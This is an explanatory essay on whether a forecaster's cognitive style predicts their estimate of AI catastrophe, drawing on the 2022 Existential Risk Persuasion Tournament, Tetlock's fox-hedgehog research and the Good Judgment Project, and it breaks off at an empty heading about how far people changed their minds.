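# Does a forecaster's cognitive style predict their estimate of AI catastrophe?

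## The question and how it is measured

Estimates of the chance that AI will cause a catastrophe differ widely, even among people who have studied the matter at length. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on threats to humanity. Some participants were superforecasters, who had top accuracy records in earlier forecasting tournaments, mostly on short-run geopolitical questions. Others were domain experts, recruited for their knowledge of one of the tournament's subjects. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, gives the median probability of human extinction from AI by 2100 as 0.38% among 88 superforecasters and 3% among 29 AI experts. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion did little to change either group's views.

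Estimates vary even more outside the tournament. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, cites estimates of 99% from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy and effectively zero from Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern machine learning.

Estimates this far apart may reflect the forecasters as much as the evidence. One possible influence is cognitive style, a person's habitual way of handling evidence and argument. Style "predicts" an estimate, in the statistical sense, if knowing a forecaster's style would help someone guess their estimate more accurately. Even if it does, we would still not know why the two are related or which forecasters are right.

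### The outcomes

In the 2022 tournament, AI extinction meant AI wiping out humanity or reducing the population below 5,000. AI catastrophe meant AI causing the death of at least 10% of humanity within five years, which is a much easier condition to meet. The experts' median for catastrophe by 2100 was 12%, four times their median for extinction. Comparing one expert's catastrophe estimate with another's extinction estimate could therefore show a fourfold difference even if the two experts agreed on both questions. The gap between experts and superforecasters also depends on the question. The experts' median was about eight times the superforecasters' for extinction, but less than six times for catastrophe.

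Existential catastrophe means human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers, but studies define unrecoverable collapse differently. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a follow-up project with 11 people concerned about AI and 11 skeptics. It counted a collapse as unrecoverable if, starting before 2100, world output stayed below $1 trillion a year, or the population below one million, for at least a million years. The philosopher Toby Ord uses a broader definition, the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Billions of people living permanently under the control of machines might meet that definition even if nobody had died. Ord's estimate for AI is 10% by 2120. Hadshar warns against comparing it directly with the tournament's figures, since both the event and the date differ. The same caution applies to p(doom), the informal name for a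 person's probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe, because people can quote one without giving a date or a definition.

Timelines, forecasts of when AI will reach a stated level of ability, are a poor substitute for any of these. In the 2023 project, the median skeptic gave a 90% chance, and the median concerned participant 88%, that AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100. For existential catastrophe by the same year, the skeptics' median was 0.12% and the concerned group's was 20%. A study that asked only the timeline question would have found almost no disagreement. The groups did disagree about a later milestone, the year when AI displaces humans as the main force deciding the future. The concerned group's median was 2045 and the skeptics' was 2450.

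Timelines are relevant to risk but cannot replace an estimate of it. After the 2022 tournament, a survey asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI cheap and capable enough to replace all human labour, had arrived by 2070. Among those who answered, the median probability of extinction by 2100 went from 0.225% to 1% for superforecasters and from 2% to 6% for experts, though the first figure in each pair covers only extinction caused by AI and the second covers extinction from any cause. Even with the assumption, the experts' median was well above the superforecasters'.

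Many surveys, especially of the general public, ask how worried people are without asking for a probability. Worry depends on how likely people think an event is, how bad they think it would be, and how much attention they think it deserves. One skeptic in the 2023 project said that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk". The tournament's superforecasters, whose median for extinction was well under 1%, still gave AI the largest share when the organisers asked them to divide an extra $10,000 among the major threats. A link between a trait and worry is therefore only indirect evidence that the trait is linked to people's probability estimates.

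### The traits

Cognitive style is distinct from intelligence. In *Actively Open-Minded Thinking and Its Measurement*, Stanovich and Toplak (2023) separate cognitive capacities, such as working memory and perceptual speed, from thinking dispositions, which they treat as cognitive styles. Capacities underlie IQ scores. Dispositions include the tendencies to collect information before making up one's mind and to hold an opinion only as strongly as the evidence warrants. People of equal ability can differ in these dispositions.

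Actively open-minded thinking is the disposition that matters most here, which means looking for evidence against one's own view and weighing it fairly. Psychologists usually measure it by questionnaire. In *The role of actively open-minded thinking in information acquisition, accuracy, and calibration*, Haran, Ritov and Mellers (2013) asked people to rate their agreement with seven statements on a scale from 1 to 7. One statement reads "People should take into consideration evidence that goes against their beliefs." Four of the seven are scored in reverse, so agreeing that changing one's mind is a weakness lowers a person's score.

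Such items ask what people ought to do, and a respondent can endorse the ideal without living up to it. Answers may also depend on how respondents interpret the word "belief". Stanovich and Toplak point out that a secular respondent may think of something easily given up, such as which supermarket has the better deli counter, while a religious respondent thinks of God. When another team replaced "belief" with "opinion", the correlation between open-mindedness and religious belief weakened from −0.42 to −0.20. The wording could also affect correlations with views on AI if one group of respondents thinks of a deep conviction about the future and another thinks of nothing in particular.

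High scorers do better than low scorers on most tests of rational thinking, but Stanovich and Toplak find no sign that high scorers are less prone to myside bias, the habit of favouring arguments for one's own side. A high score is therefore weak evidence that someone with a settled view on AI risk has weighed the other view fairly.

Cognitive reflection is the tendency to check an intuitive answer before accepting it. Researchers measure it with short puzzles, which makes it harder to fake. In the best-known puzzle, from psychologist Shane Frederick's 2005 test, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs $1 more than the ball, and the test-taker has to work out the price of the ball. The intuitive answer is 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the two together would cost $1.20. The correct answer is 5 cents. The puzzles also require some arithmetic, so a good score partly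 reflects ability.

An older description of cognitive style comes from Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies expert prediction and helped run the 2022 tournament. Tetlock placed forecasters on a continuum between hedgehogs, who reason from one big theory, and foxes, who combine many partial ones. *Expert Political Judgment*, a summary of that research, describes hedgehogs as extending their theory aggressively into every domain.

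Personality is broader than cognitive style and is standardly described by the Big Five traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Respondents rate themselves, sometimes on very short forms like the one Haran and colleagues used. The organisers of the 2023 project noticed that the skeptics met deadlines more often and answered email more fully, and wondered whether skeptics were more conscientious. Early reviewers of the project's report guessed that the concerned group was more open to experience. Both ideas remain guesses based on impressions rather than measured traits, and the organisers list them as questions for later research.

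To record a forecaster's discipline, someone has to decide who counts as an expert in what. For the 2022 tournament, two analysts sorted applicants by publications and work history, and a third settled disagreements, according to a passage that a reader quotes beneath the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. The experts and superforecasters also differed in other ways. About 42% of the tournament's experts had attended a meetup of effective altruism, a movement that gives much attention to existential risk, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. A gap between the two groups' estimates could come from knowledge, social circle or something else.

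This literature has no standard questionnaire for worldview, meaning general assumptions about how the world works, and researchers infer it from people's arguments. In the 2023 project, the skeptics tended to start by assuming that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group started from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often driven less intelligent ones extinct. *Why They Disagree* (2025) applies an algorithm to the arguments that prominent AI optimists and pessimists made on a popular podcast. Inferring worldview from arguments picks up things a questionnaire would miss, but it risks being circular, because a worldview inferred from someone's case for expecting disaster is likely to go with a high estimate.

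### The statistics

The simplest way to report a link is to compare medians. The median is the middle answer in a group, so one answer of 99% doesn't pull it up the way it would an average. But comparing medians hides how much two groups overlap, and knowing that someone is a domain expert is a poor guide to their exact estimate. Among the tournament's AI experts, the five who best predicted other participants' answers had a median of 0.24% for extinction by 2100, below the superforecasters' 0.38%.

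A correlation uses every individual's answer and runs from −1 to 1. Squaring it gives the share of the variation in one measure that a straight-line relation with the other accounts for. Haran and colleagues tested 183 Americans online and found a correlation of 0.30 between actively open-minded thinking and cognitive reflection, so each accounts for 9% of the variation in the other. Actively open-minded thinking had a correlation of 0.229 with openness, the Big Five trait that sounds most like it, which accounts for about 5% of the variation. Psychologists would call correlations of this size moderate, but they leave more than 90% of the variation unexplained, so these measures can't be substituted for one another.

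Some studies report the share of variance that a trait explains after controlling for another variable. This matters for cognitive style because intelligent people may also be more reflective, so an apparent effect of reflectiveness might be due to intelligence. Stanovich and Toplak compared scores on their open-mindedness scale with 20 tests of rational thinking and found that the scale explained variance beyond cognitive ability in 17 of them.

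Small probabilities need to be compared by ratio as well as by difference. A person who moves from 0.38% to 3% now thinks the event is about eight times as likely (3 divided by 0.38 is 7.9), but the difference is only 2.62 percentage points, the same as for a person who moves from 50% to 52.62% and has barely changed position.

Ratios work badly near the top of the scale, where a move from 90% to 99% multiplies the probability by only 1.1 but cuts the chance of escape to a tenth. Log-odds treat both ends alike. The odds of an event are its probability p divided by the probability that it does not happen, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that figure:

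log-odds = ln( p / (1 − p) )

A probability of 0.38% has odds of about 1 to 262 and log-odds of −5.57, while 3% has odds of about 1 to 32 and log-odds of −3.48. The gap is 2.09 units, compared with 0.10 for the step from 50% to 52.62%, which is the same size in percentage points. The two camps of the 2023 project, at 0.12% and 20%, are 5.3 units apart, nearly as far as the 6.0 units between 20% and Yampolskiy's 99%. An answer of exactly zero has no log-odds, so an analyst has to replace it with some small number or leave it out, and either choice can affect the result.

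The form of the question can matter even more than the analysis. In the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, a reader cites a survey of the public in which people put extinction risks about a million times lower when they answered in odds ("1 in so many") than when they answered in percentages. A member of the institute's staff replied that the size of the effect had surprised the team, but that they expected it to be weaker among the tournament's participants. The commenters called for a follow-up to find out how much weaker.

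### Three explanations

If a trait or profession is associated with higher estimates of AI risk, the link could reflect bias. People may hold to an estimate for reasons other than the evidence, and those with high estimates, low estimates or both may be wrong. Karger and colleagues suggest that the tournament's participants may have searched for confirming evidence because any embarrassing feedback on their long-run forecasts was far in the future.

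Specialists may give higher numbers than generalists because they know of dangers that generalists have not come across. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* reports a similar pattern among AI experts, in which those least familiar with safety research were also the least concerned about catastrophe.

Or it could reflect self-selection, in which people who already expected disaster chose to study it. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes how a person who is too pessimistic about catastrophes in general might seek to learn more about them and so become a domain expert.

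More than one of these explanations can be true, even of a single person. Someone might go into AI safety because they have a gloomy temperament, learn about real dangers that outsiders overlook, and then read mostly what confirms their original fear. Their survey answer would be the same high estimate whichever of these contributed most, so researchers need other evidence to separate the explanations, such as records of accuracy or of what people believed before they entered the field.

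## Which thinking styles go with accurate forecasts

Nobody can yet check a forecast of AI catastrophe by 2100. Researchers have accuracy records for forecasts on other subjects, mostly politics and economics, and mostly looking a few months or years ahead. The case for trusting good forecasters' AI estimates rests on these records.

### Foxes and hedgehogs

Tetlock collected experts' political and economic forecasts for almost 20 years and published the results in the 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*. In a 2007 public talk, *Why Foxes Are Better Forecasters Than Hedgehogs*, he put the total at 284 experts and 28,000 forecasts. According to Collins's review of the book, *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, a typical expert had a doctorate and 12 years of experience. Most questions offered three outcomes, such as a government losing, keeping or strengthening its position at the next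 election, and experts divided ten points among the three according to how likely they thought each was.

Tetlock scored the answers on calibration and discrimination. Calibration measures whether events happen as often as the forecaster's probabilities imply, so that events given a 10% chance happen about 10% of the time. Discrimination measures whether the forecaster gives higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that don't. A forecaster who gives every event a probability close to the average rate can be perfectly calibrated and still discriminate badly.

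The experts did only slightly better than "chimps", Tetlock's name for a rule that gives every outcome the same chance. They did much better than a group of Berkeley undergraduates, but worse than simple rules that extrapolated from the recent past.

Tetlock then looked for what separated the better experts from the worse ones. *Foxes vs Hedgehogs*, a blog post on the book, reports that education, years of experience and access to classified information made no significant difference. Fame had a mild negative effect. Experts on the left did about as well as experts on the right, and idealists about as well as realists. The strongest link was with cognitive style, measured on the scale from hedgehog to fox. The post gives these scores on a combined measure of accuracy, where higher is better:

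| Forecaster or rule | Score |
|---|---|
| Hedgehogs | −0.025 |
| Equal chances for every outcome ("chimps") | −0.010 |
| All experts | 0.000 |
| Foxes | 0.015 |
| Cautious extrapolation from each case's past | 0.035 |
| Formal statistical models | 0.070 |

The gap in accuracy between foxes and hedgehogs was larger than the gap between all experts and random guessing, but foxes were still much less accurate than the statistical models. The best foxes' predictions explained about 20% of the variation in outcomes, compared with an average of 47% for the models.

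Foxes were better at changing their minds. Bayes' theorem prescribes how far to revise a belief after new evidence, given the probabilities a person stated beforehand. According to a chapter-by-chapter summary of *Expert Political Judgment*, foxes made 59% of the prescribed revision when events went against them and 60% when events went their way, while hedgehogs made only 19% and 80%, respectively. Hedgehogs also predicted too much change, while foxes more often expected the status quo or something close to it.

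Someone who usually bets on the status quo will tend to give AI catastrophe a low probability, because a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity would be an enormous change. This habit improved foxes' scores because the status quo lasted more often than experts expected, but it would hurt their scores on a question where the status quo was about to end. In his talk, Tetlock credited hedgehogs with occasionally getting the most far-out predictions right, such as civil war in Yugoslavia, but said they also raised many false alarms.

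Tetlock also placed the experts on a scale from "boomsters", who were optimistic about technology, economic growth and human potential, to "doomsters", who were pessimistic. This is the book's measure of belief that comes closest to the disagreement over AI. Accounts of the result differ. *Foxes vs Hedgehogs* reports a weak but statistically significant link with accuracy but doesn't specify which side did better. The summary of Tetlock's talk reports that optimists did no better or worse than pessimists. The chapter-by-chapter summary reports that moderates were more accurate than extremists on this scale, as they were on the political ones. These accounts are roughly compatible if the two sides differed little and people at both ends did badly. They give no reason to discount an AI forecaster just for being a pessimist, and extreme views seem to have seriously hurt accuracy only among hedgehogs.

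Foxes were especially prone to overestimating probabilities when they considered detailed scenarios. Tetlock asked some of the experts whether Canada would break up, then divided the question into scenarios involving elections, referendums and economic downturns. The probabilities should have added up to 1, but Collins reports that they added up to 1.58 across all the experts and 2.09 among foxes. Foxes who then adjusted their answers to add up to 1 ended up no more accurate than hedgehogs. Arguments about AI catastrophe often take the form of detailed scenarios, and an open-minded forecaster who works through many of them could overestimate the risk in the same way.

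The political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita (2010) argues in *Judging Judgment* that Tetlock picked experts for their knowledge of facts about a country or problem, and that too few analysts work from general theories to give the hedgehog approach a fair test. Bueno de Mesquita builds forecasting models from game theory, so he has an interest in the answer. But the objection matters for AI because the case for expecting catastrophe relies heavily on general theory. Tetlock's hedgehogs held many different theories, most of which must have been wrong. Their errors also partly cancelled out. Collins reports that the average of the hedgehogs' forecasts was about as accurate as the average of the foxes'. If a group of hedgehogs all held the same theory, their errors would not cancel out in this way, and they would do very well or very badly depending on whether the theory was right.

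### The Good Judgment Project

The next large test came from the Good Judgment Project, a University of Pennsylvania team that competed in a forecasting tournament run by a US intelligence research agency. In *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015) analysed more than 150,000 forecasts made by 743 people on 199 questions between 2011 and 2013. One question asked whether North Korea would test a nuclear device within about three months. Questions stayed open for 109 days on average. All the participants had at least a bachelor's degree, and they took several psychological tests before they began forecasting.

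The team measured accuracy with Brier scores. A Brier score is the sum of the squared differences between the probability given to each possible outcome and what happened (1 if the outcome occurred, 0 if it did not). A person who gives 75% to the outcome that occurs and 25% to the alternative scores 0.25² + 0.25² = 0.125. A perfect score is 0 and the worst possible is 2. The team then adjusted the scores for the difficulty of each question. Because lower Brier scores are better, the table reverses the signs of the correlations, so a positive correlation means that people who scored higher on that measure forecast more accurately.

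| Measure | Correlation with accuracy | Share of variation |
|---|---|---|
| Number of forecasts made per question | 0.49 | 24% |
| Time spent before forecasting | 0.30 | 9% |
| Working in a team | 0.30 | 9% |
| Fluid intelligence (pattern puzzles) | 0.23 | 5% |
| Political knowledge (two tests) | 0.18 and 0.20 | 3–4% |
| Training in probability | 0.17 | 3% |
| Cognitive reflection | 0.15 | 2% |
| Actively open-minded thinking | 0.10 | 1% |
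| Describing oneself as a fox | 0.09 | 1% |
| Low need for closure | 0.03 | 0.1% |

Need for closure is the desire to reach a firm conclusion quickly. Of the last three measures, which all assess open-mindedness, Mellers and colleagues report that only actively open-minded thinking is a statistically significant predictor of accuracy. It accounts for about 1% of the variation in accuracy, compared with about 5% for the pattern puzzles.

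Even that 1% may partly reflect ability. In *Is IQ related to actively open-minded thinking?*, Erceg, Greenberg and Cobeta (2024) found a correlation of 0.43 between IQ and actively open-minded thinking among 670 people. When Mellers and colleagues accounted for intelligence, political knowledge, training and teamwork, open-mindedness no longer made a significant difference. It kept a small effect in a more elaborate model that also included effort.

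The true link may be somewhat stronger. The participants averaged 5.91 out of 7 for open-mindedness, so the study compared very open-minded people with fairly open-minded ones. The questionnaire was also short, with a reliability of 0.65, where 1 would mean no random error. The usual correction for random error divides the correlation by the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities. The accuracy scores had a reliability of 0.88, so the corrected correlation is 0.10 / √(0.65 × 0.88) = 0.13, which still accounts for less than 2% of the variation.

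The Good Judgment Project's result for foxes looks much weaker than the one in Tetlock's book. But the project used a single question, in which participants read descriptions of foxes and hedgehogs and chose which they were more like. People may not judge their own thinking style well. The participants were also volunteers answering questions on many subjects, while Tetlock studied professionals, some of whom had spent years defending a theory.

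Forecasters' behavior during the tournament predicted their accuracy better than the traits they started with. Intelligence, knowledge and open-mindedness together had a correlation of 0.31 with accuracy, while updating and time spent had a correlation of 0.54. Updating helps partly because a forecast made a week before the deadline can use news that was not available three months earlier. When Mellers and colleagues looked only at each person's first forecast on a question, the effect of updating disappeared. Most estimates of AI risk by 2100 are like those first forecasts, because the events that would correct them have not happened yet.

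Practice seems to have helped too, though the evidence is indirect. The correlation between scores on the pattern puzzles and accuracy fell from 0.22 on the first 50 questions to 0.10 on the last 50, as one would expect if experience made up for some differences in ability. But forecasters who attempted more questions did not tend to score better.

Earlier accuracy was the best predictor of later accuracy. After 25 questions had closed, the team identified the 100 best and 100 worst forecasters. The two groups stayed more than half a standard deviation apart in accuracy for the rest of the two years. The team also moved the top 2% of forecasters into elite teams after the first year. Superforecasters like these are selected for their accuracy, regardless of their thinking style.

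### Intellectual humility

Thinking style played a larger role in a more recent tournament. *Predicting progress* followed 520 people for three years as they forecast trends in global welfare, such as armed conflict and carbon dioxide concentrations. Intellectual humility, or recognising the limits of one's knowledge, consistently predicted accuracy, especially in volatile areas. Fluid intelligence and political ideology had limited predictive power. Humble forecasters updated their predictions more often and were better at judging how uncertain to be. Seeing other people's varied predictions did not make participants more accurate.

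The University of Waterloo's *The tournament* appears to describe the same project. Each spring from 2022 to 2024, experts, superforecasters and members of the public made predictions about public health, war and peace, the economy and climate change. In the second and third years, they learned how they had ranked against the other participants. They forecast one, two and twenty years ahead, but the twenty-year forecasts can't be scored until the 2040s. So the findings on humility concern short-run accuracy among people who received regular feedback.

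*Predicting progress* also compared the reasons people gave for their forecasts. Accurate forecasters wrote about uncertainty and base rates (how often similar things have happened before), while inaccurate ones relied on generalised pessimism. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* makes a similar criticism of the 2022 tournament, where people worried about AI also gave higher odds of disasters such as asteroid impacts. Pessimism about everything is a poor way to forecast welfare statistics, many of which change slowly. But this finding has little bearing on people who expect most things to go well and still have a specific reason to fear AI.

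Good method may matter as much as humility. In forecasting tournaments, Grossmann and colleagues found that social scientists were on average no more accurate than simple statistical models or the combined guesses of 802 members of the public. The more accurate scientists used simpler models and relied on past data. They also tended to have expertise in the subject they were forecasting, which had not helped the experts in Tetlock's book.

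### From short-run accuracy to AI risk

People who apply these findings to AI are making an argument with two premises and a conclusion:

1. People with an open-minded, self-critical style forecast more accurately over months or a few years.
2. People who forecast accurately over months or a few years also forecast more accurately about AI several decades ahead.
3. So people with that style give more accurate estimates of AI risk.

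The studies support the first premise, but wherever they report a correlation for open-mindedness, it is weak. Adding the second premise weakens the link further. Suppose short-run and long-run accuracy have a correlation of 0.5, which is probably generous. If open-mindedness improves long-run forecasts only through the skills that improve short-run ones, its correlation of 0.10 with short-run accuracy implies a correlation of 0.10 × 0.5 = 0.05 with long-run accuracy, or a quarter of 1% of the variation. On those numbers, a stranger's high score on an open-mindedness questionnaire should hardly affect how much anyone trusts their view of AI.

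Superforecasters have a better claim because they have records of accuracy and do not need the first premise. They still need the second, which has much less evidence. In Tetlock's book, people who did well on short-term questions also did well on longer-term ones, but the longer-term questions mostly looked no more than five years ahead. A researcher at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, looked for studies that had scored large sets of long-range forecasts and found only a few, all with serious limitations.

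The best evidence on longer periods comes from small exercises that Tetlock ran alongside the main project. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) scored forecasts that 13 people made in 1988 and 34 made in 1997. The forecasts covered which countries would become declared nuclear powers, and which would see their borders change, within 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists were clearly more accurate than the other forecasters on nuclear weapons, with an average Brier score of 0.034 against 0.057 (on a scale where 1 is the worst), but they had no advantage on borders.

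So some people can forecast some things 25 years ahead. But their advantage came from knowing the subject, and the team didn't measure cognitive style. If anything, the nuclear result favours domain experts over generalists, whereas people usually cite short-run accuracy to justify trusting generalist superforecasters on AI. The team also chose slow-moving subjects to give forecasters a fair chance, and AI has not been slow-moving.

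Mellers and colleagues cite an environment stable enough to learn from and plenty of practice as conditions for developing a skill. Their participants had both. They forecast 121 questions on average, and the organisers recalculated their scores every time a question closed. A person forecasting AI catastrophe by 2100 gets no such feedback. They can practise on short-run questions about AI, such as when a model will pass some test, but a good record on those may be little evidence that they can judge whether advanced AI would be dangerous.

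Foxes and humble forecasters do well partly by asking how often similar things have happened before, but AI has no close precedent, and people disagree about which past cases are similar. The two camps in the 2023 project reasoned from different past cases, so advice to use base rates would not have settled their argument.

Nuclear war is a closer parallel to AI catastrophe than border changes are, because it would be disastrous and has not happened since 1945. Tetlock and colleagues asked the 34 forecasters from 1997 for the probability that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat. Specialists in proliferation gave lower figures than the others for the next 10 years (5% against 13%) and the next 25 (11% against 18%). For the next 100 years the two groups nearly agreed, at 40% and 42%. The record of accuracy therefore doesn't help in choosing between high and low long-run estimates,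 because better and worse forecasters gave nearly the same ones.

The more fragile a forecaster thought nuclear deterrence was, the higher the probability they gave to nuclear war. The correlation was 0.55 for the 10-year question and 0.77 for the 100-year question, where beliefs about deterrence account for 59% of the variation in estimates. With only 34 forecasters, these figures are imprecise, but they are far larger than any correlation between thinking style and accuracy in the Good Judgment Project. Forecasters who thought deterrence was robust also had better scores on the 10- and 25-year questions. This was almost bound to happen, because there was no nuclear war in that period and lower estimates therefore scored better.

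Tetlock and colleagues recalculated the scores as if a nuclear war had broken out between 1997 and 2007. The specialists would have scored 0.85 and the others 0.73, making the specialists look like the worse forecasters. The team warns that a surprise catastrophe will always make top forecasters look worse if they were more dismissive of the danger than everyone else.

Ordinary scoring also barely distinguishes one small probability from another. The 2022 tournament's median forecasts for AI extinction were 0.38% among superforecasters and 3% among AI experts. If extinction does not happen, the Brier scores on the 0-to-1 scale are 0.0038² = 0.00001 and 0.03² = 0.0009, a difference about a twenty-sixth the size of the gap between specialists and others on nuclear proliferation. Tetlock and colleagues recommend logarithmic scoring for catastrophes, which gives a forecaster −ln(p) if the event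 happens and −ln(1 − p) if it does not. Under this rule, 0.38% and 3% would score 5.57 and 3.51 if the event happened, a heavy penalty for being too dismissive. If it did not happen, the scores would still be close, at 0.004 and 0.030.

Tetlock's older data cannot be used to test how well forecasters distinguish between small risks. The experts answered on a scale with steps of 10 percentage points, and in the long-range exercises they were told to round anything below 5% down to zero. The median estimates of superforecasters and AI experts, 1 in 260 and 1 in 33, would both have become zero. A forecaster could therefore have an excellent record on this scale without being able to tell those two risks apart.

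### Direct tests

Even if both premises held, the argument would not show whether open-minded people give high or low estimates of AI risk. To find out, researchers would have to give forecasters a validated test of thinking style and correlate the scores with their estimates. A literature search found no study that had done this. The nearest result from the 2022 tournament concerns a different kind of skill, predicting other participants' answers. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that people who were better at this gave lower estimates of every risk.

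Two studies come fairly close to addressing this question, though their participants were not forecasters. *Super-intelligence or Superstition?* (2024) tested whether cognitive style affects how much people believe predictions about their own behaviour when the predictions come from AI, astrology or a personality test. It measured cognitive style by combining cognitive reflection with need for cognition, which is the enjoyment of effortful thinking. People with higher scores did not find the AI's predictions significantly more valid. The study was about trust in an AI's output, and someone could trust that output whether they think AI is safe or dangerous.

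*Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation* (2025) is closer to the subject of AI catastrophe. It surveyed 1,850 people and measured both their need for cognition and their beliefs about AI's risks, including whether unchecked development could threaten humanity's existence. Respondents rated their agreement with statements and gave no probabilities, so a correlation between the two measures would link a thinking style to concern about AI in general. Need for cognition also differs from open-mindedness, since a person can enjoy thinking hard and use the effort to defend what they already believe.

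Researchers would need about 780 forecasters to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.10 between thinking style and estimates of AI risk at the usual 5% significance level. Open-mindedness had a correlation of that size with accuracy in the Good Judgment Project. With only the 117 superforecasters and AI experts behind the 2022 tournament's extinction medians, researchers would have the same chance only if the correlation were about 0.26 or stronger.

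## The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 people to estimate the probability of AI catastrophe and other disasters and to debate their estimates. It chose participants for their forecasting accuracy or their expertise, so the results compare accurate forecasters with experts and are only indirect evidence about thinking style.

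### Who took part and how it worked

Hadshar says the tournament had 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, but Bridget Williams, who wrote up the biology results with the institute, says it had 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Williams must be right, because 88 superforecasters answered the AI questions, more than Hadshar's total.

The 80 experts included 32 on AI, 15 on long-run risks in general, 12 on biological risks, 12 on nuclear risks and 9 on climate. The institute found them by writing to research labs, university departments and organisations working on existential risk, and by advertising on blogs and Twitter. Ezra Karger, an economist who helped run the tournament, called the group a convenience sample in an interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024, *#200*). About 500 people applied, and those who got in were willing to spend months on the project.

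The tournament had four stages:

1. Participants made forecasts alone, without seeing anyone else's.
2. They discussed and revised their forecasts in teams of their own kind, with experts on all the subjects working together.
3. The organisers merged the teams, so that superforecasters and experts had to argue with each other.
4. Each team looked at the other teams' forecasts and could revise its own again.

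All participants had to forecast the main threats to humanity for 2030, 2050 and 2100. They also answered a random selection of 45 shorter-term questions on subjects such as AI progress and the cost of clean energy. They explained their reasoning at every stage, writing more than five million words in total.

The organisers set aside money for bonuses in 2024 and 2030 to reward accuracy on the short-run questions. They used a scoring rule that gives people the highest expected reward when they state what they really believe. They also gave cash prizes to participants whose comments and explanations their teammates voted most useful.

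Questions about 2100 will resolve too late for participants to collect a bonus for accuracy, so the tournament rewarded long-run forecasts differently. Participants gave their own estimate, then predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say, and earned more the closer their predictions came. The institute calls this reciprocal scoring. Karger and colleagues had tested it on 1,500 members of the public, using short-run questions. One group had no reward for accuracy, one earned money for forecasting the outcomes accurately, and one earned money for matching superforecasters' answers. The last two groups were about equally accurate, and both were more accurate than the first.

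The tournament's published estimates of AI risk are mostly the participants' own beliefs, which carried no reward. On those questions, the tournament paid participants for accurately predicting other participants' estimates.

### The gap between experts and superforecasters

The table gives the median estimates of risk by 2100. The experts' median for each threat comes from specialists in that threat, and their median for "any cause" covers experts on all subjects.

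| Outcome by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts | Ratio | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe | 2.13% | 12% | 5.6 | 9.87 |
| AI extinction | 0.38% | 3% | 7.9 | 2.62 |
| Nuclear extinction | 0.074% | 0.55% | 7.4 | 0.48 |
| Extinction from non-human causes, such as asteroids | 0.0043% | 0.004% | 0.9 | 0.00 |
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% | 2.2 | 11 |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% | 6 | 5 |

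The Forecasting Research Institute reported that experts and superforecasters were furthest apart on AI and closest on nuclear war, measured in percentage points. But the ratios between their extinction estimates were similar for the two risks. AI experts' estimate for AI was 7.9 times the superforecasters' estimate, and nuclear experts' estimate for nuclear war was 7.4 times the superforecasters' estimate. An explanation that applies only to AI researchers would not account for the nuclear gap.

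Experts and superforecasters almost agreed on the risks from asteroids and other non-human causes, so the experts were not simply more pessimistic about everything. Karger pointed out to Rodriguez and Harris that those risks have a long historical record. The two groups seem to agree when they can look up how often something has happened, and to disagree when they have to decide which past events are relevant.

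Estimates of biological risk are harder to compare between the groups because they never fully debated the subject. The institute's funders worried that discussing engineered diseases might spread dangerous information, so the organisers left these questions for a single survey after the tournament. In that survey, the superforecasters' median was 0.8% for a catastrophe from an engineered pathogen by 2100 and 1% for one from a natural pathogen. Their medians for extinction were 0.01% and 0.0018%, respectively. One biology expert later wrote that they had rated biological catastrophe as more likely than the superforecasters did and had failed to persuade them partly because of the secrecy rules.

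Superforecasters did not consistently rank AI as the greatest danger. Their median probability of a nuclear catastrophe by 2100 was 4%, nearly twice their median for an AI catastrophe. But they thought AI was about five times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction. In the survey after the tournament, they gave nuclear risk the largest share of a hypothetical $50 billion in a world that spent nothing on preventing catastrophes. But they put AI first for both extra money and extra researchers.

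The gap on AI also depends heavily on the date:

| AI extinction by | Superforecasters | AI experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% | 200 |
| 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% | 37 |
| 2100 | 0.38% | 3% | 7.9 |

The ratio for 2030 is probably not very informative, because few people can tell one in a million from one in a hundred thousand. But the pattern continues past 2100. In the survey after the tournament, which was conditional on artificial general intelligence arriving by 2070, superforecasters gave a median probability of 3% for extinction by 2200 and AI experts gave 7%, a ratio of only 2.3. The sample was smaller (23 experts), and the question covered extinction from any cause. Still, the disagreement seems to be more about how soon AI could become dangerous than about whether it ever could.

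The groups were fairly close on when AI would reach particular abilities. The median year for an advanced AI system, which the organisers defined by a long list of abilities, was 2046 for experts and 2060 for superforecasters. Their median years for AI having written three New York Times bestsellers were 2038 and 2050, respectively. They disagreed much more about the consequences. AI experts gave a 25% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2100, while superforecasters gave it 2% to 3%. Someone can expect very capable AI by 2060 and still think that laws, caution and slow adoption will soften its effects.

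The written arguments fit this pattern. Participants who gave low estimates doubted that AI could reach the millions of people who live in remote places, or would have any reason to make the effort to kill them. They also expected regulators to keep AI away from critical systems. Those who gave high estimates expected people to hand over control because it would be more efficient, and some argued that a dangerous system would need to succeed only once. The doubts about remote populations are a much stronger objection to extinction than to a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity, which may be why the groups were closer on the second question.

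### How far people changed their minds

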